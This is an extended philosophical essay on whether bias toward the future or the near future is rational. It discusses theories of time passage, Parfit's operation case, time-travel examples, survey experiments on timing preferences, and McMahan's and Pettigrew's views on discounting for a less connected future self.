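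The growing block view treats the past and the future differently, but it seems to support the opposite of future bias. If real pleasures matter more than unreal ones, people should want their pleasures in the past, where they exist, and their pains in the future, where they don't. *Time and Value* (Horta 2007) also concludes that this view favours the past. Hare doesn't think future bias can be justified by the future being open, meaning that it isn't yet settled what will happen, either. If it is unsettled whether a painful event will happen at all, that looks like a reason to prefer it to one that has definitely happened.

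Some growing-block theorists say that the past is real but dead, meaning that past events exist but only present experiences are conscious. On this view, a past operation still exists but no longer hurts. The view is a response to the problem of how we know that we are in the present. If people in the past were still conscious, they would presumably believe that they were in the present too, and we couldn't be sure that we weren't among them.

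Miller thinks that if past pains really had stopped being painful, everyone should want their pains in the past. But she says this preference wouldn't be future bias, because a temporally neutral person would share it. Such a person gives pains equal weight whenever they occur, and has no reason to give weight to an event that isn't painful. This reasoning seems to prove too much, though. If an event matters only for the pain it contains now, nobody should worry about tomorrow's operation, which doesn't hurt now either and, according to the growing block theory, doesn't even exist.

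The remaining view is the shrinking block, on which reality loses moments as time passes. It fits future bias best, since it holds that future pains are real and past ones aren't. But Podgorski reports that almost nobody believes it, and Hare knows of no reason to accept it that would persuade someone who wasn't already future-biased. Even if the view is true, past pains did exist, and Hare isn't convinced that they should matter less because they no longer do.

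He also objects that the shrinking block would justify future bias about bad things of every kind, including a spouse's infidelity or a hated team's victory, about which he has no such bias. The surveys in the previous section weaken this objection a little, since only a minority of participants were indifferent about when such events happened. Podgorski objects more generally that if the past of a growing block is dead, the future of a shrinking block presumably is too. Future pains would then exist without anyone feeling them, and it is hard to see why they should matter just because they exist.

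A defender of passage could say that future pains matter more because they are going to happen and past pains aren't, regardless of which of them exist. This may be true, and explanations have to stop somewhere. But Podgorski notes that it makes the importance of the future a brute fact, which people would accept only because future bias already seems right to them. The passage of time was supposed to provide independent support for that intuition.

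### A better case for present bias

Podgorski suggests that these theories support present bias more strongly. According to presentism, present pains are the only real ones. Proponents of the other three views can say that present pains are the only ones anyone is feeling. If it is reasonable to care more about pains that are real and felt, it is reasonable to care more about what is happening now than about the past or future. The static view doesn't support this argument, because it doesn't single out any moment as the present.

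Someone biased only toward the present, who gave all other times the same lower weight, would disagree with Parfit's patient. Neither operation is happening while the patient waits for the nurse, so such a person would give both the same weight and should hope for the shorter, one-hour operation. The case for present bias therefore does not help to show that the patient's actual hope is reasonable.

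This reasoning may also go too far. If pain matters only when it is real and felt, tomorrow's pain shouldn't matter at all, rather than just mattering less than today's, and nobody would have a reason to see a dentist before a tooth started to hurt. Defenders of present bias can reply that tomorrow's pain has some weight because it will be real. But yesterday's pain was real, so they would need to say how much weight each of these facts deserves, and the metaphysics of time doesn't seem to determine that. Podgorski claims only that present bias deserves more attention than it has had, and that these views support it better than they support future bias.

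### An operation in the Middle Ages

Karhu's example of a trip to 1350 separated the world's past from the traveller's own. Podgorski uses a similar case to test whether the passage of time could justify future bias. A patient, Deloreas, must have an operation without an anaesthetic. She can have it tomorrow, when it will take one painful hour, or travel to the Middle Ages, where it will take two. The medieval operation is in the world's past but in her own future. If she gave pains in the world's past less than half the usual weight, she would choose to go, which intuitively would be irrational.

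Miller tests this more carefully with two cases. In the first, a traveller is going back 300 years and can leave tomorrow or the day after. If she leaves tomorrow, a filling will expand on the way, and she will need three hours of agonising surgery with a pedal-driven drill when she arrives. If she waits a day, she won't need any treatment. A traveller who gave no weight to pain in the world's past wouldn't care which day she left. Miller expects readers to think that the traveller should care.

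This is compatible with giving such pain a bit less weight than usual, so in the second case the traveller must choose between two equally painful three-hour surgeries. She can have one tomorrow, before she leaves, or one 300 years ago, after she arrives. If p is the weight someone gives to pain in the world's past, the two options are worth −3 and −3p respectively, so anyone whose p is below 1 should prefer the surgery in the past. Miller predicts that people will be indifferent and will think that they ought to be. She hasn't surveyed people about either case, though she mentions other studies in which philosophers correctly guessed how most people would feel about the timing of their own pains and pleasures.

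These reactions support Karhu's conclusion that future bias follows the order of events in a person's own life. Podgorski concludes that anyone who wants to justify the bias should look at how a person's earlier and later experiences are related, not at the structure of time. Someone who accepts the static view could then justify the bias in the same way as anyone else, because people's experiences have a personal order on that view too.

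Believers in passage can resist these examples by denying that time travel is possible in a world where time passes. If only the present exists, as presentism holds, the traveller has nowhere to go. And if time passes because present events cause the next ones to become present, causes can't work backwards. The examples would then make sense only in a static world, where nothing is past in the sense that believers in passage have in mind, so the examples wouldn't show that being past in that sense makes no difference.

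Another possibility, which Miller takes from Peter van Inwagen, is that a time traveller takes the present back with her and erases everything that has happened since the time she travels to. The Middle Ages will then be present again when Deloreas arrives. Her operation is in the world's future as well as her own, so the example no longer separates the two.

Miller and Podgorski both think that people's reactions to time-travel stories are informative even if the stories are impossible. Someone who believes she is about to travel to a medieval surgeon will dread the operation, which suggests that she cares about what lies ahead in her own life. This is good evidence of what people care about, but weaker evidence of what would justify caring about it. Miller allows that an event might be in someone's personal past *because* it is in the world's past, at least where time passes. A defender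 of passage could also say that people are wrong about time travel, since they have only lived where personal time and the world's time match. Podgorski admits that this is possible but finds it unpromising, mainly because the theories of passage had given so little reason to favour the future in the first place.

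## The case for temporal neutrality and the replies to it

Neutralists believe that rationality requires temporal neutrality, so they think future bias is a mistake. In their view, nobody has a reason to mind a pain less because it is past, or to want a pleasure less because it is a year away. If the passage of time doesn't justify future bias, something else might, or the bias might need no justification.

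The idea appears as early as Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares people who favour near pleasures to people who think nearby objects are larger than distant ones. Żuradzki's *Time-biases and Rationality* traces it through later philosophers. Hume noticed that he always resolved to choose the greater good when he planned a year ahead, but his resolve weakened as the time came closer. Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who sees a person's present and future from nearly the same distance. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure what they would be. John Rawls rejected utilitarianism but agreed with Sidgwick that rationality implies "an impartial concern for all parts of our life".

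Sidgwick thought temporal neutrality was common sense. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* (Scheffler 2021) replies that he was almost certainly wrong, since most people have robust preferences that conflict with it. Sidgwick and Rawls were mainly criticising people who take a smaller good now over a larger one later, and they said little about past pains. More recently, David Brink and Meghan Sullivan have argued that the same principle rules out future bias.

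### Two arguments

Podgorski separates two arguments in this tradition. The argument from arbitrariness goes like this:

1. At any given time, a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience is near or distant, or past or future, is an arbitrary difference.
3. A time-biased person's preferences depend on it.
4. So time bias is irrational.

The argument from prudence appeals to self-interest:

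1. Rationality requires a person to prefer what is best for her life as a whole.
2. A time-biased person sometimes prefers what is worse for her life as a whole.
3. So time bias is irrational.

Both arguments seem to condemn Parfit's patient, since a life with nine extra hours of agony is, other things equal, a worse life.

Sullivan calls a difference arbitrary when it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. A preference for chocolate over vanilla can pass this test. The difference between the flavors gives nobody a reason to prefer chocolate, but people who choose it usually do so because they enjoy it more, which is a good reason. Garfield, the character who hates pain on Mondays, has no similar reason, because pain feels the same to him every day of the week.

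People can also be reasonably mistaken about their reasons. Someone who drinks poison that she reasonably thinks is water isn't irrational, and someone who reasonably believes that timing matters might be rational to care about it even if it doesn't matter. Podgorski mentions that one way to avoid this problem is to ask only about people who are fully informed.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit's example of an arbitrary preference was Future-Tuesday Indifference. A man with this preference cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this indifference was irrational because it rests on a property that is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line".

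Sharon Street has defended the man who is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. She thinks that a person's reasons come from his own values, so someone whose values really fit together this way would have no reason to worry about next Tuesday. If he seems irrational, that may be because philosophers describe him too briefly for anyone to imagine him properly. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, explains that Street distinguishes two ways of understanding the case. In one of them, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets what he arranged for himself. His earlier and later time-slices are then effectively in conflict, with the earlier ones arranging for the Tuesday one to suffer. The post proposes a third interpretation because such a drastic change of preference complicates the case.

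Garfield is a better test than Parfit's man, who treats Tuesdays differently from other days and also treats future Tuesdays differently from present ones. Either of these might be what seems wrong with Parfit's man. Garfield minds pain on Mondays more whether the Monday is past, present or future, so his preferences at different times never conflict. If he is irrational, it must be because of what he cares about.

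Humeans would deny that Garfield is irrational. Hume wrote that reason doesn't forbid someone to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. On this view, there are no reasons for or against a person's most basic preferences. Humeans can still criticise preferences that rest on false beliefs or that conflict with one another, as when someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. But Garfield has no false beliefs about Mondays, and his preferences are consistent. Sullivan describes the rule against arbitrary preferences as a basic requirement of consistency. Podgorski seems right to disagree, because the rule demands a justification for each preference, even one that is consistent with the others.

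One can also reject the rule without going as far as Hume. Lowry and Peterson, whose work Podgorski discusses, accept that there are reasons for some desires but think others rest on neutral grounds, with no reasons on either side. They consider such desires permissible, much as an action is morally permissible when there are no moral reasons for or against it.

Another reply is that Garfield's own desire gives him a reason. Many philosophers think it is good for people to get what they want. Garfield wants not to be in pain on Mondays, so a Tuesday operation is better for him in one respect, and if he has reason to care about his own good, he has reason to prefer Tuesday. The usual restrictions on this theory of well-being limit it to desires about one's own life, desires that one still has when they come true, or desires that one is glad to have, and Garfield's desire could meet all three.

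A preference that creates its own justification is suspicious, because Garfield can't originally have formed it for a reason that didn't exist until he had it. Podgorski answers that Garfield might begin with an arbitrary preference and later come to hold it for the new reason. But this would make almost any preference rational once someone had held it for long enough, and it is hard to believe that Garfield could become rational in this way when he chooses surgery without an anaesthetic to avoid a Monday.

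The argument from arbitrariness therefore works only if rational people need reasons for their basic preferences and those reasons don't come from the preferences themselves. Both claims are controversial. Parfit was so sure that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational that he rejected the theories that permit it. Someone more attached to those theories could conclude that the indifference is very odd but not irrational.

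### What is best for a whole life

This dispute also arises for the argument from prudence. A Humean will say that caring about one's own good is optional too. And if getting what one wants is part of one's good, Garfield may not be acting against his interests.

It also implies that anyone who knowingly gives up some of her own well-being to help a stranger is irrational, which few people believe. A weaker premise would be that a rational person must care about her own good to *some* extent. But Garfield can accept that, because he cares about his life as a whole as well as about Mondays.

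Neutralists sometimes answer that they mean prudential rationality, which Sullivan describes as governing what people should prefer given their self-interest. Podgorski replies that one could just as well define "competitive rationality" as what makes sense for someone who wants to win a game. Nobody has to care about winning, so neutralists would need to show that people do have to care about their self-interest. They would also need to show that nothing else can reasonably outweigh self-interest, although someone who sacrifices her comfort to make beautiful art doesn't seem irrational. If the neutralist explains that art is worth caring about and the date of a pain isn't, she is relying on the argument from arbitrariness again.

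Brink connects prudence with compensation. Someone who gives up a pleasure now for a larger one later is compensated for her sacrifice, whereas someone who sacrifices for another person may not be. This is a good reason not to neglect one's future when making a choice. It has less bearing on Parfit's patient, who is only hoping and isn't accepting a loss at one time for a gain at another.

### The trouble with condemning only near bias

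Many philosophers have held the hybrid view that near bias is irrational but future bias is permissible or even required. Parfit challenges this view. As Phillips summarises his argument, the obvious objection to near bias is that *when* something happens doesn't affect how much it matters, and if that is true, it also shouldn't matter whether the thing has already happened.

The natural answer is that people can change the future but not the past. But someone who knew she would unavoidably be tortured this afternoon would still care about it more than if it had happened yesterday. And people generally have no reason to prefer pleasures they control to equally good ones they don't. *No tears for spilt milk*, a doctoral thesis from the University of St Andrews, defends the hybrid view by combining the difference in control with considerations about agency and about which emotions it is prudent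 to have. Such a defence has to explain why the difference in control still matters when the future pain is unavoidable.

Some who treat near bias and future bias differently object more to future bias. Żuradzki finds it very hard to say what is irrational about near bias but thinks that future bias violates a basic requirement of rationality. Economists have typically allowed people to discount the future if the rate is constant, for reasons to do with exploitation, and have said little about the past.

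Neutralists have also tried to show that future bias is arbitrary without assuming that timing never matters. They use what Latham and colleagues, in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, call "preference-pattern arguments". They argue that if people are future-biased about only some things, and no significant difference separates those things from the rest, then the bias probably isn't a response to reasons. Parfit and Tom Dougherty contrasted one's own pain with other people's, and Brink and Dougherty contrasted pleasures and pains with events that nobody feels.

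The astronaut surveys count against both of these, because most participants did not make either distinction sharply. Even a sharp contrast would not settle how to respond to it, because someone could remove it by becoming future-biased about everyone instead of neutral about herself.

Karhu describes a case in which other people's past pain seems to count. Amy and Betty each need two very painful operations. Amy's first was yesterday and took five hours. Betty's first is later today and will take four. Both will have a five-hour operation tomorrow, and a single dose of a drug can shorten it by an hour for one of them. Amy will have suffered more in total, ten hours to Betty's nine, and Karhu expects almost everyone to give her the drug. But if other people's past pain didn't count, anyone who wanted to help the worse-off patient would have to give it to Betty, who has nine hours ahead of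 her to Amy's five. So the surveys may show what people wish for one person at a time without showing how they think pain should count when two people need the same thing.

### Do the two biases have the same causes?

Someone could defend the hybrid view by saying that the two biases are unrelated. For instance, impatience might cause near bias, while something more respectable causes future bias. Latham, Miller and Norton (*Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, 2023) tested whether people with one bias tend to have the other.

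This experiment reused the astronaut story, with added details to rule out other explanations. The food machine had never broken down in a million days of travel, and it adjusted the meal to what the astronaut liked or hated that day. Each participant chose between having the meal tomorrow and having it in a year, and between having had it yesterday and having it tomorrow. Of 460 recruits, 215 answered the questions and passed the checks.

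| Preference | Favourite meal | Most disliked meal |
|---|---|---|
| Near-biased | 57.1% | 33.3% |
| The opposite | 23.5% | 49.0% |
| None | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| Future-biased | 77.3% | 72.9% |
| The opposite | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| None | 8.4% | 14.6% |

People who had one bias tended to have the other, and the association was moderate (a coefficient of 0.36, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But the strengths of the two preferences were only weakly correlated, at 0.22 for good meals and 0.24 for bad ones, so the strength of one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the strength of the other.

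Latham and colleagues infer that the biases probably share at least one cause. They add that each explanation philosophers have offered for one bias could also explain the other. For example, if people care less about the past because they can't control it, they might care a little less about the distant future because they control it less than they control tomorrow. If a lack of control makes it reasonable to discount the past, it should also be reasonable to discount the distant future, though by less. A defender of the hybrid view would have to hold that only a complete lack of control justifies discounting.

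This counts somewhat against the hybrid view, but there is a simpler explanation for the association. Both questions offered a meal tomorrow. Someone keen to have her favourite meal tomorrow would give the near-biased answer to one question and the future-biased answer to the other, and so would someone anxious not to have a horrible meal tomorrow. The answers might therefore be correlated because of how people feel about tomorrow, without showing much about how they regard the past or the distant future. The table also shows that people can have one bias without the other, since most wanted the bad meal to be in the past but about half preferred to have it tomorrow rather than in a year.

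Even a shared cause wouldn't prove that the two biases are equally rational. Latham and colleagues say they only want to shift the burden of proof, so that philosophers who approve of one bias but not the other have to explain what makes the difference.

### Past selves and future selves

Karhu tries to explain the difference by how a person is related to herself at other times. Many philosophers have thought that self-interest depends on more than whether some future person will be me. People often care less about what will happen to them after severe dementia, even if they expect to be the same person then. Jeff McMahan therefore proposed that the strength of someone's self-interested reason to care about an event depends both on how good or bad the event is and on how strongly she is now related to the person it will happen to. Identity is symmetric, since if I am the same person as someone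 in the past, he is the same person as me, but Karhu suggests that the relation behind self-interest may not be.

He supports this with two cases. In the first, you learn that you will be vaporised in your sleep tonight and that, by coincidence, an exact duplicate of you will appear in your bed. This seems almost as bad as dying. In the second, you learn that this happened last night and you are the duplicate. That would be unsettling, but Karhu would mind it far less. He explains the difference by saying that self-interest follows chains of dependence in only one direction. What you will think and feel tomorrow depends on what you are like now, but what you thought and felt yesterday doesn't.

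Someone could object that the second case seems less bad only because people are already future-biased. Karhu's other argument is meant to avoid this objection. In it, a surgeon divides a man's brain and transplants each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. The original man is called Wholly, and the other two are called Lefty and Righty.

1. Wholly should care about Lefty's pain, and about Righty's, as fully as he would about his own.
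2. Anyone who should care this fully about another person should also give that person's self-interested concerns about as much weight as that person should.
3. If self-interest ran equally in both directions, Lefty should care this fully about Wholly.
4. So Lefty should share Wholly's concern for Righty, and mind Righty's coming pain about as much as his own.
5. That is absurd, so self-interest doesn't run equally in both directions.

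This argument is ingenious, but a neutralist can reply that Lefty should mind the pain Wholly felt as much as if it were still to come, without having to take over Wholly's concerns about what would happen to other people later. Karhu admits that caring about what happens to someone at a certain time doesn't strictly imply sharing the interests he had then in what happens at other times, but he finds it hard to see how the two could differ much.

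Podgorski accepts that the dependence runs one way but doesn't see why that should matter. A teacher influences her students' beliefs, just as her own teachers influenced hers, but this gives her no reason to care more about her students than about her teachers. A person's influence on her own future mind is far more intimate, so the comparison isn't decisive. Still, someone could as easily feel a special concern for the past selves who made her what she is.

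The proposal also seems to imply absolute future bias, because if self-interest never extends to the past, we should have no self-interested concern about past pains. Karhu notes that most people don't treat past pleasures that way. He suggests that concern for one's past self might be a kind of sympathy, or that self-interest might extend to the past to a lesser degree. One-way dependence wouldn't explain the second suggestion, and Karhu concedes that without an explanation it comes close to assuming what he wants to prove.

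The main attraction of his view is that it can explain why future bias might be reasonable about oneself but not about others. Nobody's present mind stands in this relation to another person at any time, so the relation gives nobody a reason to care more about someone else's pain tomorrow than about that person's pain yesterday. Theories that appeal to the passage of time can't explain the difference this way, because time passes for everyone.

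### Living in one direction

Scheffler thinks that neutralists go wrong by isolating one preference from the rest of a person's life. Thomas Nagel describes his account in a London Review of Books review of Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025). Scheffler says the future is in our "deliberative landscape". We need to attend to a coming pain because someone may be able to prevent it and can at least prepare for it. Once it is over, we no longer need to, and relief is an appropriate way of recognising how bad it was. Many other attitudes also have a direction in time, such as guilt and pride about what we have done, and hope and fear about what is to come. Scheffler thinks that someone who tried to feel the same about every part of her life would no longer be leading it.

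Grief is one of Scheffler's main examples. A person who has lost someone she loves usually grieves less as the years go by, although the death is no less real. Scheffler thinks this happens because her reasons for getting on with her life never went away, and she gradually starts to respond to them again. In another example, a writer who will produce six good books in her life may care how many she has yet to write.

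A neutralist can accept most of this. As Philosophy, et cetera (2007) argues, it makes sense to fear an explosion before it happens and not afterwards, for much the same reason that it makes sense to run beforehand. Neutrality is a claim about what people should prefer, and useful feelings can change with time even if those preferences don't. So Scheffler needs to show that it is appropriate for the patient not only to feel relief but also to *prefer* ten hours of past pain to one hour of future pain. His remarks about preparing for pain support this if the patient can prepare, but less so if he can't do anything about the pain and will soon forget it.

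The economist Tyler Cowen raises a related objection in Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025). Neutralists say only that timing doesn't matter when other things are equal, and other things aren't equal between a writer who has written six books and one who still has six to write. Cowen also warns that if neutralists set aside *every* difference between the past and the future, their view becomes trivially true. The operations case avoids that problem because the remaining differences are few and easy to name. The pain feels the same, the patient won't remember it, and he has no decision to make.

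Cowen also asks what discount rate Scheffler would use to weigh experiences at different times, and suspects that any definite answer would look weaker than neutrality. But Scheffler could reply that asking for a rate is a mistake, because each attitude has its own proper course. Grief and gratitude, for example, don't fade at the same speed.

### Trusting the intuition, or refusing to judge it

Future bias may need no deeper explanation. Podgorski imagines a patient who shrugs when her doctor says her operation is still to come, and finds this reaction bizarre. Chris Heathwood suggests it is reasonable to prefer any amount of past pain to the slightest future pain.

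Trusting such intuitions may be the best defence available, but it doesn't help the hybrid view as much as it seems to. Near bias is also very common, and people who act on it don't usually feel that they are being irrational. Latham and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most non-philosophers think the two biases differ in rationality. Intuitions about absolute future bias are also less firm. Someone with this bias wouldn't care whether she pressed a button that made it true that she had been through a year of torture, and Latham and colleagues doubt that anyone is like that.

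Phillips tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. Someone has such a preference if a magician offers them either a wonderful holiday in their past or a merely pleasant one in their future, and they prefer the future one.

1. It makes sense to call a preference rational or irrational only if the person could adequately represent both alternatives to herself.
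2. To represent the past holiday adequately, she has to represent it as past, since that is why she wants it less.
3. She also has to imagine it from the inside, to judge how enjoyable it was, and so has to represent it as present.
4. Nobody can represent the same experience as past and as present.
5. So it makes no sense to call her preference rational or irrational.

Phillips considers several ways she could make the comparison. She could compare two complete lives, one with each holiday, but neither holiday would be past or future. She could imagine how things would be now if she had gone on the wonderful holiday, but she would be comparing a real holiday with a fuzzy memory. Phillips argues that near bias avoids this problem because it can consist in what a person does. A child who grabs one marshmallow may be acting irrationally whatever she is thinking.

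The weak point is the claim that imagining an experience from the inside means representing it as present. People can vividly remember last year's toothache while knowing that it is over. They can imagine the pain as it felt then without believing that it is happening now. Phillips allows that the best response to her argument may be to give up her conditions on representation, because it seems so obvious that people can assess these preferences. If her argument did succeed, it would not favour the bias, because it would rule out both the neutralists' complaint against the patient and his defenders' claim that his hope is reasonable.

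### Growing old, dying and being born

Parfit separately asked whether people would be better off without future bias. Timeless, his neutral character, would feel no relief when a pain was over, but he would also be spared sadness when a pleasure was over. Parfit thought people would gain overall, because they have some choice about what they dwell on. They need to remember a few bad events to avoid repeating them, but could let themselves forget most of the others and keep going over the good ones.

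The benefit of being free of future bias would be greatest in old age. As people get older they have less to look forward to and more to look back on, and future bias prevents the past from making up for the shrinking future. Parfit thought that someone without the bias who was going to die tomorrow would not be greatly troubled, because he would still have his whole life to look back on. This assumes the life was a good one. Someone with a miserable past might need the bias more than anybody. And even if most people would be happier without the bias, that wouldn't make it irrational, just as a belief isn't false because it is depressing.

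In 1986, Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer used the same psychology to answer an argument by the Roman poet Lucretius. He had argued that the time before a person's birth is a mirror image of the time after her death, so since nobody is upset about not having existed earlier, nobody should be upset about ceasing to exist. Many philosophers answer that death is bad because it deprives people of pleasures they would otherwise have had, but being born later than one might have been seems to do that too. Brueckner and Fischer replied that death takes away future pleasures, while a late birth takes away only past ones. Philosophy Talk's *Earlier Birth and Later Death* explains that, on this view, the difference in people's attitudes to death and birth is a special case of their preference for pleasures to be in the future.

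Building on a criticism Yi made in *Brueckner and Fischer on the Evil of Death*, *New Reflections on the Mirror* (2020) argues that, in one sense, a late birth can deprive someone of future pleasures just as death can, so future bias can't explain why people regard the two so differently. Jens Johansson objects that whether an event is bad for someone doesn't depend on what it is rational for her to care about. If he is right, future bias could explain why people *mind* death more than late birth without showing that death is worse for them.

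Another difficulty is that the surveys suggest future bias is at most part of the reason people don't regret the time before they were born. If a pleasant year is worth 1, a person loses 10 by dying ten years early and 10p by being born ten years late, where p is the weight she gives to past pleasures. Hardly anyone is bothered at all by having been born when they were, so if future bias were the whole explanation, p would have to be close to zero. But most astronauts' answers about their favourite meals implied a p of more than a tenth. If p were a fifth, being born ten years late would seem as bad as dying two years early.

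Brueckner and Fischer also need the bias to be reasonable if it is to justify the difference in attitude as well as explain it. A consistent neutralist would have to regard ten good years missing from the start of a life as no better or worse than ten missing from the end. She could start to regret her late birth or, as Parfit would have preferred, mind her death less.

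## Near bias and discounting one's own future

Near bias usually concerns future experiences, but much of the evidence for it comes from choices about money. In the usual experiment, as Callender describes it, people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. But someone who would rather have $100 now than $102 in a year may not be near-biased. She could invest the $100. She might expect to be richer in a year, when $102 would make less difference to her, or she might die before she collects it. These are good reasons to discount money, but they don't apply to an hour of pleasure that she is certain to have. She can't invest it, and it will be just as pleasant however rich she is.

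A person might also discount a pleasure forty years away because she has little in common with the person she will be by then. The delay would then matter only because people change in that time. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) described near bias as a discount rate with respect to time, and corrected Hume's suggestion that it favours only the immediate future. In *Reasons and Persons*, he defended a discount rate based on the weakening of a person's psychological ties to her later self. The two rates would often give similar results, but the second isn't a pure time preference.

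### Getting the pain over with

Many people prefer to get pain over with, whereas near-biased people should want to put it off. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) had 35 people choose between series of painful electric shocks at different times, up to about 15 minutes away, and then gave them the shocks they had chosen. Two people did not mind the shocks. The other 33 chose the later series only 29% of the time, although it was the milder one about half the time. As a result, they took the larger number of shocks in about a third of their choices.

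Eight of the 33 always chose the earlier shocks, however many there were, and another 12 tended to. Seven showed no preference about timing and mostly chose the smaller number of shocks. Only four consistently leaned toward later shocks, as near bias would predict. The remaining two preferred the earlier shocks when the difference in delay was short and the later ones when it was long. A separate group of 30 people chose between imaginary painful dental appointments up to eight months away, and they also generally found pain worse to contemplate the longer they had to wait for it.

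Story and colleagues explain this by dread. In their model, a future pain has two costs:

cost of a pain at delay T = w(T) × pain + dread felt between now and T

A near-biased person would still rather have the pain now if the dread of waiting outweighs the discount on later pain, as in Parfit's example of the postponed treatment. In the best-fitting model, dread grew stronger as the pain approached, so an extra week of waiting adds less dread when the pain is already months away.

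A preference for early pain is also compatible with temporal neutrality, since even a neutral person would rather avoid a week of dread. This may be why about half of the astronauts in the previous section wanted their disliked meal tomorrow rather than in a year. The preference weakened when the experimenters presented the same shocks as a reduction from a larger number, though on the whole people still wanted to get them over with.

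### Near and distant pasts

People can also be near-biased about the past, preferring their pleasures to be recent and their pains to be long ago. Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events*, tested whether the same people have both biases. Their 488 participants imagined being the astronaut and considered a favourite or disliked meal, a community prize or embarrassing photographs. Each person answered one question comparing tomorrow with a year from now, and another comparing yesterday with a year ago.

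On average, people's answers about the future and the past were much the same. In each direction, some people wanted the event close, some wanted it far away and some didn't care. But a person's answer about the future barely predicted their answer about the past (the correlation was 0.02).

If people cared less about events the further they were from the present, their answers about the past and the future should have been correlated. If near bias came only from anticipation, nobody should have been near-biased about the past. Greene and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are at work. One may be that recent events are easier to remember, so people who want to keep a pleasant memory want the event to be recent. Like dread, that would be a side effect rather than a pure time preference. Because there was only one question about each direction, careless answers could hide a modest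 correlation, but a strong one seems unlikely.

### Caring less about a less connected self

Parfit starts his defence of discounting by asking why people have a special concern for their own futures. He rejected the obvious answer, that the future person will be them, because of cases like the one in the previous section, where a surgeon divides a man's brain between two bodies. McMahan explains in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* that the man can't be identical to both of the people who wake up, since they are two different people. Yet his relation to each of them contains most of what matters to him in surviving. So what matters must be the relations that normally make up identity, and for Parfit these are psychological.

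A direct connection holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait. Psychological connectedness depends on how many direct connections there are between a person at two times. Psychological continuity needs only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy may remember nothing from when she was ten, but she is continuous with the child if enough connections hold from each day to the next. Connectedness comes in degrees, which identity doesn't, and Parfit used this to argue as follows:

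1. Connectedness is one of the two relations that give a person reason to be specially concerned about her future. The other is continuity.
2. It can be rational to care less when one of the grounds for caring holds to a lesser degree.
3. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
4. So it can be rational to care less about one's more distant future.

If this works, it also answers the argument from arbitrariness, because the nearer self would differ from the more distant one in a way that matters.

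In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan uses a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person is related to her later self. This number replaces the weight w in Strotz's formula. Someone who will be as closely related to herself in ten years as she will be tomorrow should give both times the same weight. McMahan measures psychological unity by how much of a person's mental life carries over, how rich it is, and how far later states refer back to earlier ones, as a memory refers to an experience. He also counts the physical and functional continuity of the brain.

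Experiments suggest that people discount their future partly because they feel less connected to their future selves. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, students who read that graduating from college would change who they were made more impatient choices about real money than students who read that it would not. Feeling disconnected also made people more impatient in choices where uncertainty about their future preferences should have made no difference. Urminsky's review, *The Role of Psychological Connectedness to the Future Self*, reports similar evidence from field and brain studies. But connectedness weakens toward the past too, so if it were the main source of near bias, people's answers to Greene's two questions should have been more alike. These findings also don't show that people are right to discount a self they feel distant from.

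The theory seems to discourage people from improving themselves, since learning and growing up involve losing old beliefs and desires. McMahan answers that deliberate improvement creates new connections, because the later self fulfils the earlier one's wish to change. When improvement happens by accident, he thinks the loss of unity is usually too small to outweigh the benefit. He does allow that suddenly turning into something like a god might not be in a person's present interest.

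### A cure that erases memory and character

McMahan's best-known example is the Cure. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years, though without pain or disability. A treatment would cure you but destroy all your memories and radically change your personality and values. You could then expect to live about sixty more years, and those years alone would be better than your whole life without the treatment.

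McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking the treatment would be wise, and many to be deeply opposed. He thinks this is because the future it offers is "too much like someone else's future". You would survive, but your present self would be too weakly related to the later one to care about those years in the normal way. If each year were equally good with or without the treatment, sixty years with it would be worth less than five without it only if you discounted the sixty to less than a twelfth of their usual weight.

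McMahan finds further support in how people think about the beginning of life. Most people, he says, don't think that the death of a late-term fetus is a terrible tragedy for the fetus, even though it loses an entire life. The discount explains this, since a fetus has hardly any psychological ties to the adult it would become. He admits that it is somewhat circular to use these beliefs to support his theory and the theory to defend the beliefs, but he thinks each can make the other more credible. The argument won't persuade anyone who does think the death is a tragedy for the fetus.

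Podgorski doesn't share McMahan's reaction to the Cure, and suspects that most people would take the treatment if they were sure of surviving it. He also offers other explanations for refusing it. A life that falls into two unrelated parts may be worse, even if the second part is very good. Or it may be rational to favour the goals one has now over those one will only have later. Someone with five years left can finish projects she cares about and spend time with people she loves while she still remembers them. After the treatment she would have other projects and love other people, but that isn't what she wants now.

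These explanations have different consequences for near bias. A person who favours her present goals can give little weight to her later self's strange ambitions and still give full weight to that self's pleasure, as long as one of her present goals is to have a pleasant life.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how people should choose when they expect their values to change. In one of his examples, Fernando can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew would base the choice on a combination of the values a person has at different times, giving some more weight than others. According to Podgorski, Pettigrew defends discounting by comparing temporal neutrality with utilitarianism. Critics object that utilitarianism alienates people from their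 own projects by making them serve everyone's good equally. Pettigrew thinks that neutrality likewise alienates a person from her present concerns by making her give equal weight to future selves who don't share them.

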